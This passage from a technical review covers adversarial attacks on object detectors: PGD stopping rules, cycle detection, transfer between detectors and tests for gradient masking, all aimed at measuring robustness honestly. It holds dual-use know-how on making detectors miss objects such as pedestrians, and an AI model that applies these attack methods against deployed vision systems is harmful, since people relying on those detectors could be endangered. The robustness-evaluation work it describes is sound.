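DAG has no epsilon-ball, so stopping the loop as soon as possible helps keep the perturbation small. PGD has a fixed budget, and a tester who reports AP at ε = 8 doesn't count a smaller perturbation as a better result. Stopping a PGD run early on a detector therefore saves time but can make the attack weaker than the budget allows.

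### How an early stop overstates robustness

Suppose a street photograph contains ten cars, and the attack hides one at step 2, five by step 6 and all ten by step 9. Suppose also that the attack goes the same way on every photograph in the test set, that the detector reports no false boxes, and that a hidden car leaves no box, not even one with a low score.

| Stopping rule | Ends at step | Cars still detected | AP over the test set |
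|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong output | 2 | 9 | 90% |
| Half the objects gone | 6 | 5 | 50% |
| All objects gone | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The detector, loss, budget and step size are the same in all three rows. A tester who used the classifier's rule, which stops the attack at the first mistake, would report an AP of 90% even though the attack can make the detector miss every object. An untargeted attack on a detector therefore needs a stricter stopping rule.

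Stopping when all the objects have vanished can leave AP unchanged. In practice, "vanished" means that a box's score has fallen below the display threshold, but AP ranks boxes by score and also counts those below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the loop ends with the ten correct boxes at scores between 0.45 and 0.49. A user sees an empty street, but if every false box scores below 0.2, the correct boxes are still at the top of the ranking and AP is as high as it was without the attack.

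A few more steps might have pushed the correct boxes' scores down to 0.05, below those of many false boxes. If 90 false boxes then outrank all ten correct ones, precision never exceeds 10 out of 100, so AP is at most 10%. In both cases, the user sees a street with no boxes.

The stopping rule should match the metric the tester reports. For AP, the safest choice is to run every image for all T steps without a success test. For a success rate at a fixed display threshold, the loop can stop once the attack succeeds at that threshold, which the tester should state. A single run can provide both metrics if the program records the step at which the attack first succeeds on each image and then continues to step T.

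### Keeping the best image or the last one

Carrying on has its own risk, because PGD doesn't increase the loss at every step, and an object that vanished at step 9 can reappear at step 10. Most simple PGD programs return the last image. Auto-PGD instead keeps the image with the highest loss, which on a classifier is a sensible measure of progress. On a detector, the loss can pick the wrong image:

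| Step | Detection loss | Objects still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 2 |
| 9 | 34 | 0 |
| 10 | 36 | 1 |

Here the image from step 10 is both the last one and the one with the highest loss, but the detector finds one of the objects again, so the image from step 9 is the better attack. The loss rose from step 9 to step 10 because the errors on some boxes became more extreme, as in the dog example, where pushing one box's score far down gave a higher loss than hiding all three.

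A tester could instead keep the image with the fewest detected objects and use the loss to break ties. Counting objects has the same problem with the display threshold, so for AP it is better to add up the scores of all boxes that correctly match a true object and keep the image with the lowest sum. This sum is still an approximation, because AP also depends on how the false boxes in other images rank. Choosing by a measure of accuracy is fair because a white-box attacker can run the detector on every image and pick the most damaging one, but the same rule has to apply to every detector in a comparison.

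To keep the best image, the program only has to store one extra copy of the image and its score. The program can also calculate AP for both the last images and the best ones from the same run. A large gap between the two AP values suggests that the attack is oscillating near the end, perhaps because the steps are too big.

Programs usually attack several images together in a batch, and the attack succeeds on them at different steps. If the program ends the whole batch at the first success, the other images get too few steps. If it continues until the attack has succeeded on every image, the images that finished earlier keep changing, and the detector may find objects in them again. Each image therefore needs its own success flag. When an image passes the test, the program stores it and either ignores later changes or removes it from the batch, which also reduces computation.

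Removing images from a batch shouldn't affect the rest, but it can in two ways. Batch normalisation layers in training mode calculate averages over the batch, so each image's gradient depends on the other images. Keeping these layers in test mode avoids this. Programs also pad the images in a batch to a common size, so removing the largest image can change the padding around the others. Fixing the padded size in advance prevents this.

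### Cycle detection

If an attack fails within its step limit, another 100 steps might still have made it succeed. Doldo and colleagues can rule this out in one case, when the loop produces exactly the same perturbation twice.

The proof is short. Plain PGD calculates the next perturbation from the current one alone, because the image, label, network and step size are fixed:

δₜ₊₁ = F(δₜ)

Let F be one full step, including the gradient, its sign, the move and the projection. Suppose the perturbation after step 40, δ₄₀, is identical to δ₃₈. Then δ₄₁ = F(δ₄₀) = F(δ₃₈) = δ₃₉, δ₄₂ = δ₄₀, and the loop alternates between the same two perturbations forever. It has already tested both, and neither fooled the classifier, so it can stop because more steps would not change the result.

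The argument holds only if the step size is fixed and there is no momentum. With momentum, the next step also depends on the previous movement, so the same perturbation can be followed by different ones. If the step size shrinks, the step from δ₄₀ is shorter than the step from δ₃₈.

Two features of PGD make exact repeats common, even in an image with 150,000 values. If a run starts from the clean image and uses steps of ε/4, each value can take only nine positions. Many values also end up at the edge of the ball and stay there. In the earlier example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, one value alternates between 4 and 6. If a second value always has a positive gradient, it climbs to 8 and stays there, so the pair repeats every two steps.

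Doldo and colleagues saw this pattern on real classifiers, mostly with cycles of length two. In one run on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between consecutive signed gradients settled at about 0.7. Since every entry was +1 or −1, about 15% of the entries changed sign at each step. The researchers found cycles only at the edge of the ball, and suggest that the attack's steps often point toward a peak of the loss outside it.

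To detect a repeat, the program has to compare each perturbation with all the earlier ones. For an 800-by-1333 image, one perturbation takes about 13 megabytes, so storing 1,000 of them would take about 13 gigabytes. Doldo and colleagues store a hash of each perturbation instead. They multiply the perturbation by a fixed vector of random numbers and add up the products to get a single number, which the program stores and checks against the earlier ones. The graphics card calculates the hash, and only the result has to move to the main processor.

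Two different perturbations could in principle have the same fingerprint, which would stop the loop too soon. To guard against this, the program can take one more step after a match and check that the next fingerprint also repeats.

The savings are large but uneven. These are the results with T = 1,000 and steps of ε/4 on the twelve robust classifiers:

| Dataset | Number of classifiers | Reduction in PGD steps |
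|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% on one, 90% to 92% on the others |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% on one, 95% to 96% on the others |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | Under 2% on two, 96% on the others |

Robust accuracy was the same, to two decimal places, with and without cycle detection on all twelve classifiers. The ordinary PGD already stopped when it fooled the classifier, so the savings come from images on which the attack failed. On the two CIFAR-100 classifiers with almost no savings, the typical such image hadn't entered a cycle after 1,000 steps, and the fingerprints made the attack up to 2% slower.

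### Does the proof hold for detectors?

Doldo and colleagues tested only classifiers, but their proof doesn't involve labels. It requires only that each update depend solely on the current image. A one-stage detector such as SSD or YOLOv3 meets this condition if the attack uses the full training loss, keeps all layers in test mode and holds the true boxes fixed. DETR can meet it too. Its matching changes with the predictions, but the same image always gives the same predictions and therefore the same match.

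The training loss of a two-stage detector usually involves random sampling, so the same attacked image can give a different gradient each time. The standard loss of Faster R-CNN, for example, uses 256 randomly chosen anchors per image in the first stage and a random sample of the proposals in the second. Even if δ₄₀ equals δ₃₈, δ₄₁ may differ from δ₃₉ because the loss draws new samples, so a repeat doesn't prove that the attack is in a cycle.

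The tester can make the proof valid again by using the same random seed at every step, so that the same image always gets the same sample. But the attack then covers only the anchors in that one sample, which may leave out the second dog candidate. Including every anchor and proposal in the loss removes the randomness without leaving any out, but it uses more memory. It also makes the attack more thorough, so it is probably the better choice even for a tester who doesn't care about cycles.

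Some operations that detectors rely on, such as enlarging a feature map, can give slightly different gradients each time they run on a graphics card. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so most of these differences have no effect. But among three million values, a few gradients are likely to be close enough to zero for their signs to flip, and one flip is enough to break an exact repeat. Signed gradients from steps two apart would still have a similarity close to 1. Doldo and colleagues mention this measure as a possible inexact test, and it may suit detectors better than a fingerprint, though it wouldn't prove that the attack is stuck.

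Even where the proof holds, cycle detection saves little in a short attack. On the classifiers with large savings, the images on which PGD failed entered a cycle after a median of 33 to 40 steps on the CIFAR datasets and 72 to 88 steps on ImageNet. An attack of 20 steps, which is common on detectors, would usually finish before the first repeat. The method is worth adding to a run of several hundred steps. In such a run, a proven cycle also means that the run will never improve on the best image found so far, which is useful when there is no simple yes-or-no test of success.

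### How many steps, and what they cost

Zhang and Wang plotted mAP against the number of PGD steps for SSDs on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8. Under both the classification-loss and localisation-loss attacks, the ordinary SSD's mAP fell below that of the adversarially trained SSDs within a few steps and then approached zero. The adversarially trained SSDs' mAP stayed roughly level as the number of steps grew.

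A level curve shows only that more steps of the same size don't help. Smaller steps may still make the attack stronger. The original tests of this defence used steps as large as the budget, which leave each pixel value only three possible positions. With 20 steps of ε/4, Li, Chen and Hu measured 19.6 under the classification-loss attack, compared with the 29.1 that Zhang and Wang report for their best method. The two tests may have used separately trained copies of the detector, so the step size may not explain the whole gap.

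With a suitable step size, the returns from more steps shrink quickly, at least on classifiers. When Doldo and colleagues ran the same fixed-step attack on seven CIFAR classifiers, doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points. The gains are much larger at low step counts. Going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 4 points.

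The number of steps used to attack detectors has varied a lot. TOG used 10, and Li, Chen and Hu used 20. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) used 40 for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG, with L2 budgets, to test an SSD whose layers limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. They chose these numbers so that the perturbation would reach its full budget on every model. As with an L∞ budget, this is only a minimum requirement for the number of steps.

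Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector, about the same work as training on one image. The COCO test set in the TOG report has 5,000 images and the training set has 117,264, so it is easy to compare the cost of a test with the cost of training. Chow and colleagues also measured about one second per COCO image for ten steps on YOLOv3, or 0.1 seconds per step:

| Steps per image | Passes for 5,000 images | Equivalent training epochs | Time at 0.1 seconds per step |
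|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 hours |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 hours |
| 50 | 250,000 | 2.1 | 6.9 hours |
| 100 | 500,000 | 4.3 | 14 hours |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 43 | 5.8 days |

An epoch is one pass over the training set. The times come from a 2020 measurement, and newer hardware should cut them considerably, but the ratio to training stays the same. A 20-step test costs less than one epoch. A 1,000-step test, the usual recommendation for classifiers according to Doldo and colleagues, costs more than half as much as training some detectors, since Zhang and Wang trained their COCO models for about 70 epochs or more. (Doldo and colleagues equate a 1,000-step test on ImageNet with 100 training epochs, but 50,000 test images and 1.28 million training images give about 39.)

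These figures are for one attack on one detector. Testing every combination of three losses and three step sizes multiplies them by nine. Random restarts multiply them again, although the tester can skip the remaining restarts for any image in which the detector already misses every object, by whatever measure the tester reports.

If attacking the full test set takes too much compute, the tester can attack fewer images or take fewer steps. Attacking fewer images is usually better, because too few steps make every detector look more robust than it is, and by different amounts. A random sample makes AP noisier, but the tester can estimate that noise by drawing several samples. Lébé and colleagues sampled from LARD, a set of about 52,000 test images in which the detector has to find airport runways. The four attacks for which they report results add up to 180 steps per image, so a full test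 would have taken about 9.4 million passes for each detector, which was impractical with images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images instead, which took 180,000 passes.

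## What the attack does to different detectors

When the attacker has access to the gradient, PGD cuts the AP of an undefended detector to nearly zero, whatever the detector's design. When the attacker computes the perturbation on one detector and uses it against another, the damage ranges from almost total to barely noticeable.

### Undefended detectors

The 2020 TOG report by Chow and colleagues gives a useful historical baseline. It covers YOLOv3 with two backbones, Darknet-53 and the lighter MobileNet, and SSD at two input sizes. The first three attacks take at most ten steps, and all four have a budget of about 8. These are the mAP scores in per cent:

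| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (least likely class) | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), PASCAL VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), PASCAL VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD, 300 pixels, PASCAL VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD, 512 pixels, PASCAL VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

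The larger SSD keeps 9.9 points of AP under the vanishing attack but only 0.8 under the mislabelling attack, so the higher score isn't evidence of robustness. Part of the difference may come from TOG's stopping rule, since boxes just below the display threshold still count towards AP.

For the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues needed 8 hours to compute the universal perturbation from 12,800 training images, but adding it to a new image takes about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack. They computed each perturbation with the gradients of the detector they then attacked, so the column doesn't show what an attacker without access to those gradients could do. They call the attack black-box because the attacker needs no gradient at the time of use.

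Li, Chen and Hu ran a harder test on COCO, with half the budget (4) and 20 steps of size 1. Their three detectors have the same backbone, ResNet-50, and very different designs. Faster R-CNN has two stages, FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster. These are the AP50 scores of the undefended versions:

| Detector | Clean | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Class-weighted sum |
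|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Neither the newer designs nor the smaller budget saved the detectors. An attack on the box coordinates alone is enough to ruin all three.

### Missed objects, false boxes and small objects

Li, Chen and Hu also looked at which mistakes cost the most accuracy, using the analysis tool that comes with COCO. The tool draws a precision-recall curve at an IoU threshold of 0.75 and then redraws it several times, forgiving one more kind of mistake each time:

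1. Lower the IoU threshold to 0.5.
2. Forgive boxes in the wrong position.
3. Forgive confusion with a similar class, such as a dog labelled as a cat.
4. Forgive confusion with any other class.
5. Forgive boxes on the background.

The area under the curve grows at each step, and the growth measures how much accuracy the detector loses to that kind of mistake. The area still missing at the end comes from objects the detector didn't find at all.

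The classification-loss attack mainly made all three detectors miss objects and draw boxes on the background. The detectors in this part of the study had been adversarially trained, so the breakdown covers the mistakes of detectors that still partly work under attack.

When a detector's class loss also covers background candidates, PGD can raise the loss by lowering the scores of candidates on real objects, which hides the objects, or by raising the scores of background candidates, which creates false boxes. There are thousands of background candidates, so PGD has many places to create false boxes. Changing a dog's predicted label to "cat" also raises the loss, but only a few candidates cover the dog.

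Object size hardly matters on the undefended detectors, because the classification-loss attack leaves an AP of at most 0.1 on small objects and 1.1 on large ones. The adversarially trained versions do show a difference. These are their COCO AP scores before and after the attack, with the share that survives:

| Detector | Small objects | Share kept | Large objects | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
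| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 → 5.6 | 37% | 40.7 → 22.2 | 55% |
| FCOS | 16.4 → 6.4 | 39% | 40.8 → 22.4 | 55% |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 → 5.3 | 42% | 49.6 → 26.7 | 54% |

Li, Chen and Hu conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. That explains how the sizes rank, but small objects also lose a larger share of their accuracy. They suggest that small objects are hard to detect even without an attack, and that the parts of a detector meant to help with them, such as features at several scales, stop working properly under attack. Geometry probably also contributes. Shifting a box sideways by 5 pixels gives an IoU with its old position of 0.6 if the box is 20 pixels wide and 0.95 if it is 200 pixels wide, and COCO's AP includes strict IoU thresholds.

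### Separate scores for finding and naming objects

Because hiding and relabelling objects can lead to almost the same mAP, Winter and colleagues add two measures to their benchmark:

- **APloc** is average precision after merging all classes into one. A box counts as correct if it is in the right place, whatever its label.
- **Classification success ratio (CSR)** looks at each real object and takes the highest-scoring box that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. CSR is the share of all real objects for which that box has the correct class.

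Suppose a test set contains ten objects, and the detector finds and labels all of them correctly with no false boxes:

| What the attack does | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Relabels four objects | 100% | 60% |
| Hides four objects | 60% | 60% |
| Adds 90 false boxes on the background that outrank the correct ones | at most 10% | 100% |

A hidden object lowers CSR as much as a relabelled one, because Winter and colleagues' formula divides by all real objects, although they describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. A fall in CSR therefore indicates relabelling only if APloc stays about the same.

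Together, the two measures distinguish the attacks quite well. EBAD, which changes labels, lowered the CSR of a YOLOv3 by 51.0% and its APloc by only 19.5%. OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features, lowered the APloc of a Faster R-CNN by 97.5% and its CSR by 72.9%.

In absolute terms, that Faster R-CNN still put a correctly labelled box on about 24% of the objects, yet its APloc was only about 2%. The correct boxes must therefore have ranked below a great many false ones, which fits the background errors that Li, Chen and Hu found. (The published table gives identical APloc and CSR figures for two other detectors, FCOS and Mask R-CNN, which is probably a copying error, so neither row is reliable.)

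### Attacks computed on another detector

An attacker who can't get the target detector's parameters can run the attack on a different detector, called the surrogate, and then give the resulting image to the target. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes transfer across training sets, input resolutions, backbones and detection algorithms. It notes that transfer across detection algorithms can be difficult because the models may rely on different features.

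Xie and colleagues found in 2017 that DAG's perturbations transferred mostly between networks with the same structure. When they trained two copies of a small-backbone Faster R-CNN on different data, perturbations from one copy lowered the other's mAP from 58.7% to 13.1%.

Adversarial images can transfer poorly even between two implementations of the same detection algorithm. When Winter and colleagues ran TOG's untargeted attack on the YOLOv3 that comes with the TOG code, its mAP fell from 78.7% to 1.9%. The same images lowered the mAP of a YOLOv3 from another software library only from 75.8% to 59.5%, so the researchers left TOG out of their benchmark.

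An attack can also cause a different type of mistake when it transfers to another detector. Chow and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a person on a bicycle so that the smaller SSD mislabeled both objects. The larger SSD instead added false boxes to the same image. This is a single example, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that targeted attacks transfer.

### Why the backbone matters more than the head

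Researchers often use the word "head" for the modules that turn the backbone's features into boxes. Li, Chen and Hu compared the effects of backbone and head by building six detectors from three heads and two backbones, and attacking each one with images computed on all six. Besides ResNet-50, they used ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone of similar size. Here are two of the targets, with AP50 scores:

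| Attacked detector | Clean | Own gradient | Surrogate with the same backbone but another head | Surrogate with the same head but another backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (FCOS) | 41.0 |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 (Faster R-CNN) | 35.3 |

The surrogate with the same backbone does more damage to both detectors, by 4.7 points on the Faster R-CNN but only 1.4 points on the DN-DETR. The backbone's share of the network doesn't explain the smaller gap on the DN-DETR, because about 23 million of its parameters are in the backbone and 20 million are in the rest of the network.

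A likelier reason is that every head depends on the backbone's features, so an image that corrupts those features harms whichever head receives them. Li, Chen and Hu also started every ResNet-50 detector from the same pre-trained network and trained the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate, so the backbones had similar parameters as well as the same architecture.

These six detectors had all gone through adversarial training, but the benchmark by Winter and colleagues supports the same conclusion on undefended ones. They trained seven detectors on COCO, tested them on PASCAL VOC, and ran OSFD on three surrogates. The table gives the relative fall in mAP in per cent, with "own" where the surrogate and the target are the same detector:

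| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | From YOLOv3 | From Faster R-CNN | From Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7 | 95.7 (own) | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 91.3 (own) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (own) |
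| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Adversarial images computed on Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, reduced the mAP of FCOS and DETR, which have the same backbone, by more than 93%. They reduced the mAP of the four detectors with other backbones by between 15% and 78%. DINO, a later relative of DETR, has a backbone from the Swin family of transformers, and the most effective surrogate against it was the only other detector with a Swin backbone.

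Plain PGD also transfers poorly between backbones. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), ten steps with a budget of 16 lowered the mAP of a two-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone from 33.5% to 0.02% on 500 COCO images. The same attacked images lowered the score of a version with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.7% to 45.0%. The lighter MobileNet version oddly has the higher clean score, so the two scores may use different metrics, but that would not explain such a large difference between the drops.

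Pham and colleagues report much better transfer. They computed adversarial images on a large YOLOv8 and reached success rates of 80% on a Faster R-CNN, 84% on RetinaNet (a one-stage detector) and 74% on a Swin detector, while DAG reached 16% in the same comparison. But their attack has no epsilon-ball, and larger perturbations generally transfer better. Without a common limit on the perturbation, we can't tell whether the higher success rates come from the method or from the size of the change.

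### AFOG and the transformer detectors

In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve transformer detectors using each detector's own gradients, and all twelve lost most of their accuracy. The DINO row could therefore mislead readers into thinking that transformer detectors are robust.

Their attack, AFOG (attention-focused offensive gradient), is PGD with one addition, a map that scales the perturbation at each pixel:

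x_adv = Π( x + A · P )

P is the perturbation, which starts at random and changes as in ordinary PGD. A is the attention map, which starts at 1 everywhere and also changes in every iteration, following the normalised gradient. Map values above 1 strengthen the perturbation at a pixel, up to the limit set by the projection, and values below 1 weaken it. The loss is the sum of the box and class errors, measured against the detector's output on the clean image.

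The attack takes ten steps with a budget of 0.031, or about 8. Yahn and colleagues also tested a vanishing form and a fabrication form. These are COCO AP scores for five of the twelve detectors:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing form | Fabrication form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 40 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 48 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
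| DINO, Swin-L | 217 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DETA | 219 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| EVA | 1,037 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

Size offers little protection, since even EVA, with over a billion parameters, drops to an AP of 4.1. The attack's goal matters a lot. DETA keeps 40% of its accuracy under the general form of AFOG but only 6% under the vanishing form, so testing only the general form would overstate its robustness. The vanishing form leaves all twelve detectors with an AP of 5.1 or less.

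The attack takes longer on larger detectors. Ten steps take about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR and 54 seconds on EVA, so attacking 5,000 images on EVA takes roughly 75 hours on one graphics card.

Yahn and colleagues say that the attention map improves the attack by 15.1% on average and by up to 30.6%, relative to the already small AP that the attack leaves without the map. The largest gain was on InternImage, where AFOG reduced AP from 56.9 to 7.3. Without the map, AP would have been roughly 10, so most of the damage comes from PGD itself.

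The AFOG paper's comparison with eleven earlier attacks makes AFOG look much further ahead than that. On the Swin detector, the best earlier attack reduced AP to 42.3 and AFOG reduced it to 7.3, which the paper presents as an improvement of 82.7%. The earlier figures come from other papers, and seven of the eleven attacks, including the best one on Swin, computed their perturbations on a surrogate model rather than on the target detector, so the gap mostly reflects the advantage of having the target's gradient.

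AFOG and TOG, which both use the target's gradient, had similar results on three convolutional detectors. AFOG reduced mAP to 2.3% on YOLOv3, 0.5% on SSD and 2.4% on Faster R-CNN, while TOG reduced it to 0.6%, 0.9% and 2.6%, respectively.

AFOG fails on some images, most often because the detector still finds the main subject. In one example, the attention map missed a fire hydrant in the foreground, and DETR still detected it after ten attack steps.

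### Why DINO resists one attack and not the other

Winter and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors such as DINO, while Yahn and colleagues broke a DINO with the same Swin-L backbone. These findings are compatible because Yahn and colleagues' attack, AFOG, follows the gradient of the detector it attacks, whereas no attack in the benchmark had DINO's gradient. AFOG lowered DINO's AP by 87%. In the benchmark, OSFD, using other detectors, lowered DINO's mAP by 15% to 40%, and the two relabelling attacks, EBAD and CAA, lowered it by less than 5%. The datasets and metrics differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but adversarial images clearly exist for DINO, and attacks built on older detectors rarely find them.

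Using a transformer also doesn't reliably protect a detector from transferred attacks. DETR has a transformer head on a ResNet-50 backbone, and OSFD cut its mAP by about 90% with every surrogate. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone and still lost 78% to 86% of its mAP to images computed on convolutional detectors. Of the three, only DINO kept most of its accuracy. Winter and colleagues say that the robustness of YOLOX and DINO may come partly from the test design, because neither served as a surrogate. They add that most attack code relies on older software that doesn't include such detectors.

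An attack can fail to transfer even when the surrogate and the target are the same network, as the resizing test of AFOG on DETR showed. Chow and colleagues call this kind of transfer cross-resolution.

An attack might transfer better to DINO from a surrogate more like it. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which attacks the encoder's attention layers, reports that its method works on both DETR and DINO, although the two compute attention differently. It also cites an earlier analysis in which adversarial images transferred easily between variants of DETR but much less well to Faster R-CNN. If such images transfer as easily to DINO, it will be less resistant than it was in the benchmark once attackers start using modern transformer detectors as surrogates.

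## Telling a robust detector from a failed attack

If PGD finds an image within the budget on which a detector misses a pedestrian, that image is enough to show that the detector is vulnerable at that budget. If PGD finds no such image, either none exists or the attack wasn't good enough to find it, and the tester sees the same high AP in both cases.

### What an attacked AP proves

Robust AP at a budget ε is the lowest AP that any choice of allowed perturbations, one per test image, could produce. An attack makes one such choice, so the AP measured under it is an upper bound on the robust AP.

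When a detector is tested with several attacks, its robust AP is at most the lowest AP that any of them leaves. If three attacks leave 41, 22 and 26, the bound is 22, and the other two results don't tighten it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, suggest summarising several attacks by either their mean or their worst case. The mean here is about 30, which is a looser bound, and a tester could raise it by adding a weak attack.

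### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients are useless to the attack even though adversarial images still exist inside the ball. Developers often cause it by accident, and it can arise in several ways in a detector.

Saturated scores can make a failed attack look like robustness, a rounding problem that Croce and Hein found on a classifier. If a dog candidate has a raw score of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its confidence score s to exactly 1, and the gradient of −log(s) becomes zero. On a classifier, the gradient for the whole image would vanish, and a careful tester would notice. On a detector, thousands of other candidates still supply a gradient, so the pixels change and the loss rises, but the detector still finds the dog. Dividing the raw scores by a constant fixes the problem in both cases.

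Preprocessing can also block the gradient. If a defence rounds pixel values or compresses the image as a JPEG before the network receives it, the preprocessed image changes in jumps, so the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can avoid this by applying the operation on the forward pass and computing the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged. Rounding changes the image very little, so the resulting gradient is roughly right.

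If a defence resizes the image by a random factor or adds fresh noise on every run, each gradient the attacker computes fits only one random draw. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Nguyen and colleagues describe this technique, expectation over transformation, as a way to make printed attacks survive changes in lighting and viewing angle, but it also works on random defences. With ten draws per step, a 20-step attack takes 200 passes instead of 20.

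A separate module that changes the network's behaviour can mislead an attack even when the gradient exists, as AARD's discriminator did when the attack's steps were too large.

### Five checks on the attack

Gradient masking and plain programming errors leave similar traces. The checks below catch many of both:

| Check | Why a sound attack passes | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| AP falls to nearly zero as ε grows | At ε = 128, the ball around every photograph contains the same plain grey image, on which no detector can find anything | Masked gradients, or a budget in the wrong units |
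| More steps never raise AP | A longer run visits every image that the shorter run visited, and can keep the best one | Steps that are too large, a program that returns the last image, or a loss that doesn't track AP |
| Many steps do more damage than one | A single step uses only the gradient at the clean image | A misleading gradient near the clean image, or steps too short to cross the ball |
| The detector's own gradient does more damage than transferred images | An attacker with full access could use the transferred images as well | Harmful images that the gradient doesn't lead to, the clearest sign of masking |
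| Restarts or another strong loss change AP only slightly | An attack near the worst case has little left to gain | A loss with many poor peaks, or one that ignores some of the detector's mistakes |

Failing a check shows that something is wrong with the attack. Passing all five doesn't prove that the attack is strong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only undefended detectors, but some of their results fail the checks anyway. EBAD, the relabelling attack, lowered the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN by 24.3% with one step and by 22.4% with ten. On YOLOv3 the figures were 25.8% and 22.0%. The cause was a shrinking perturbation rather than masking. They observed that the perturbation usually started at the full limit of 10 and shrank to around 5 after several iterations, so the extra steps made it less visible instead of more harmful.

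They also ran EBAD on seven detectors, attacking each with images computed on every one of the seven. Six of the detectors were damaged most by their own gradient. A small YOLOv3, for example, lost 43.4% to its own gradient and at most 7.6% to images from any other detector. DETR, the exception, lost 8.0% to its own gradient, 8.2% to images from the small YOLOv3 and 8.8% to images from RetinaNet. With 500 test images, gaps that small could be noise, but DETR's own gradient should have done clearly more damage than the others. Nguyen and colleagues list DETR among the relatively robust detectors. However, AFOG destroyed most of a DETR's accuracy using its own gradient, so EBAD's low figure mostly reflects a weak attack.

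An attack can do more damage with more steps, as it should, and still be weak. Nguyen and colleagues' version of TOG's untargeted attack lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 by 16.9% with one step and 55.6% with ten. But the ten-step attack left the undefended detector with an AP50 of 25.8 at a budget of 10, while Li, Chen and Hu got an undefended Faster R-CNN down to 0.1 at a budget of 4. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the original's.

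A useful sixth check is therefore to run the identical attack on an undefended detector. If that detector's AP doesn't collapse, the attack can't show that any defence works.

### Why there is no AutoAttack for detectors

Classifier researchers commonly test robustness with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. It has no settings for the tester to tune, and it counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

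AutoAttack's four attacks all assume that an image has one label. The first two run Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss built from the gaps between the correct class's score and the highest scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth uses no gradient and instead changes random squares of the image, keeping a change if the correct class's lead shrinks. A detector has no single lead or boundary, and a rule that counts failures image by image doesn't carry over to AP.

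The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The random-squares attack may use 5,000 forward passes per image, or 25 million for the 5,000 test images of COCO. Running 20 steps of PGD on the same images takes 100,000 forward passes and 100,000 backward passes.

Li, Chen and Hu replaced AutoAttack with their three 20-step PGD attacks, which differ only in the loss. These attacks cover the check on different losses, but they report no restarts. The gradient passes through the whole detector, including any defence inside it.

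They did run a control on an undefended network, but for a related task, panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background class. Their classification-loss attack reduced a standard network's score on that task to 1.5, compared with 12.3 for an earlier team's attack.

Their recipe hasn't become a standard. The two defences from 2026 discussed next use different attacks, different norms and different step counts.

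### A detector with limited sensitivity

LipSSD, the defence by Lébé and colleagues, limits how far the class scores can move when the image changes. A network g is L-Lipschitz if, for every perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

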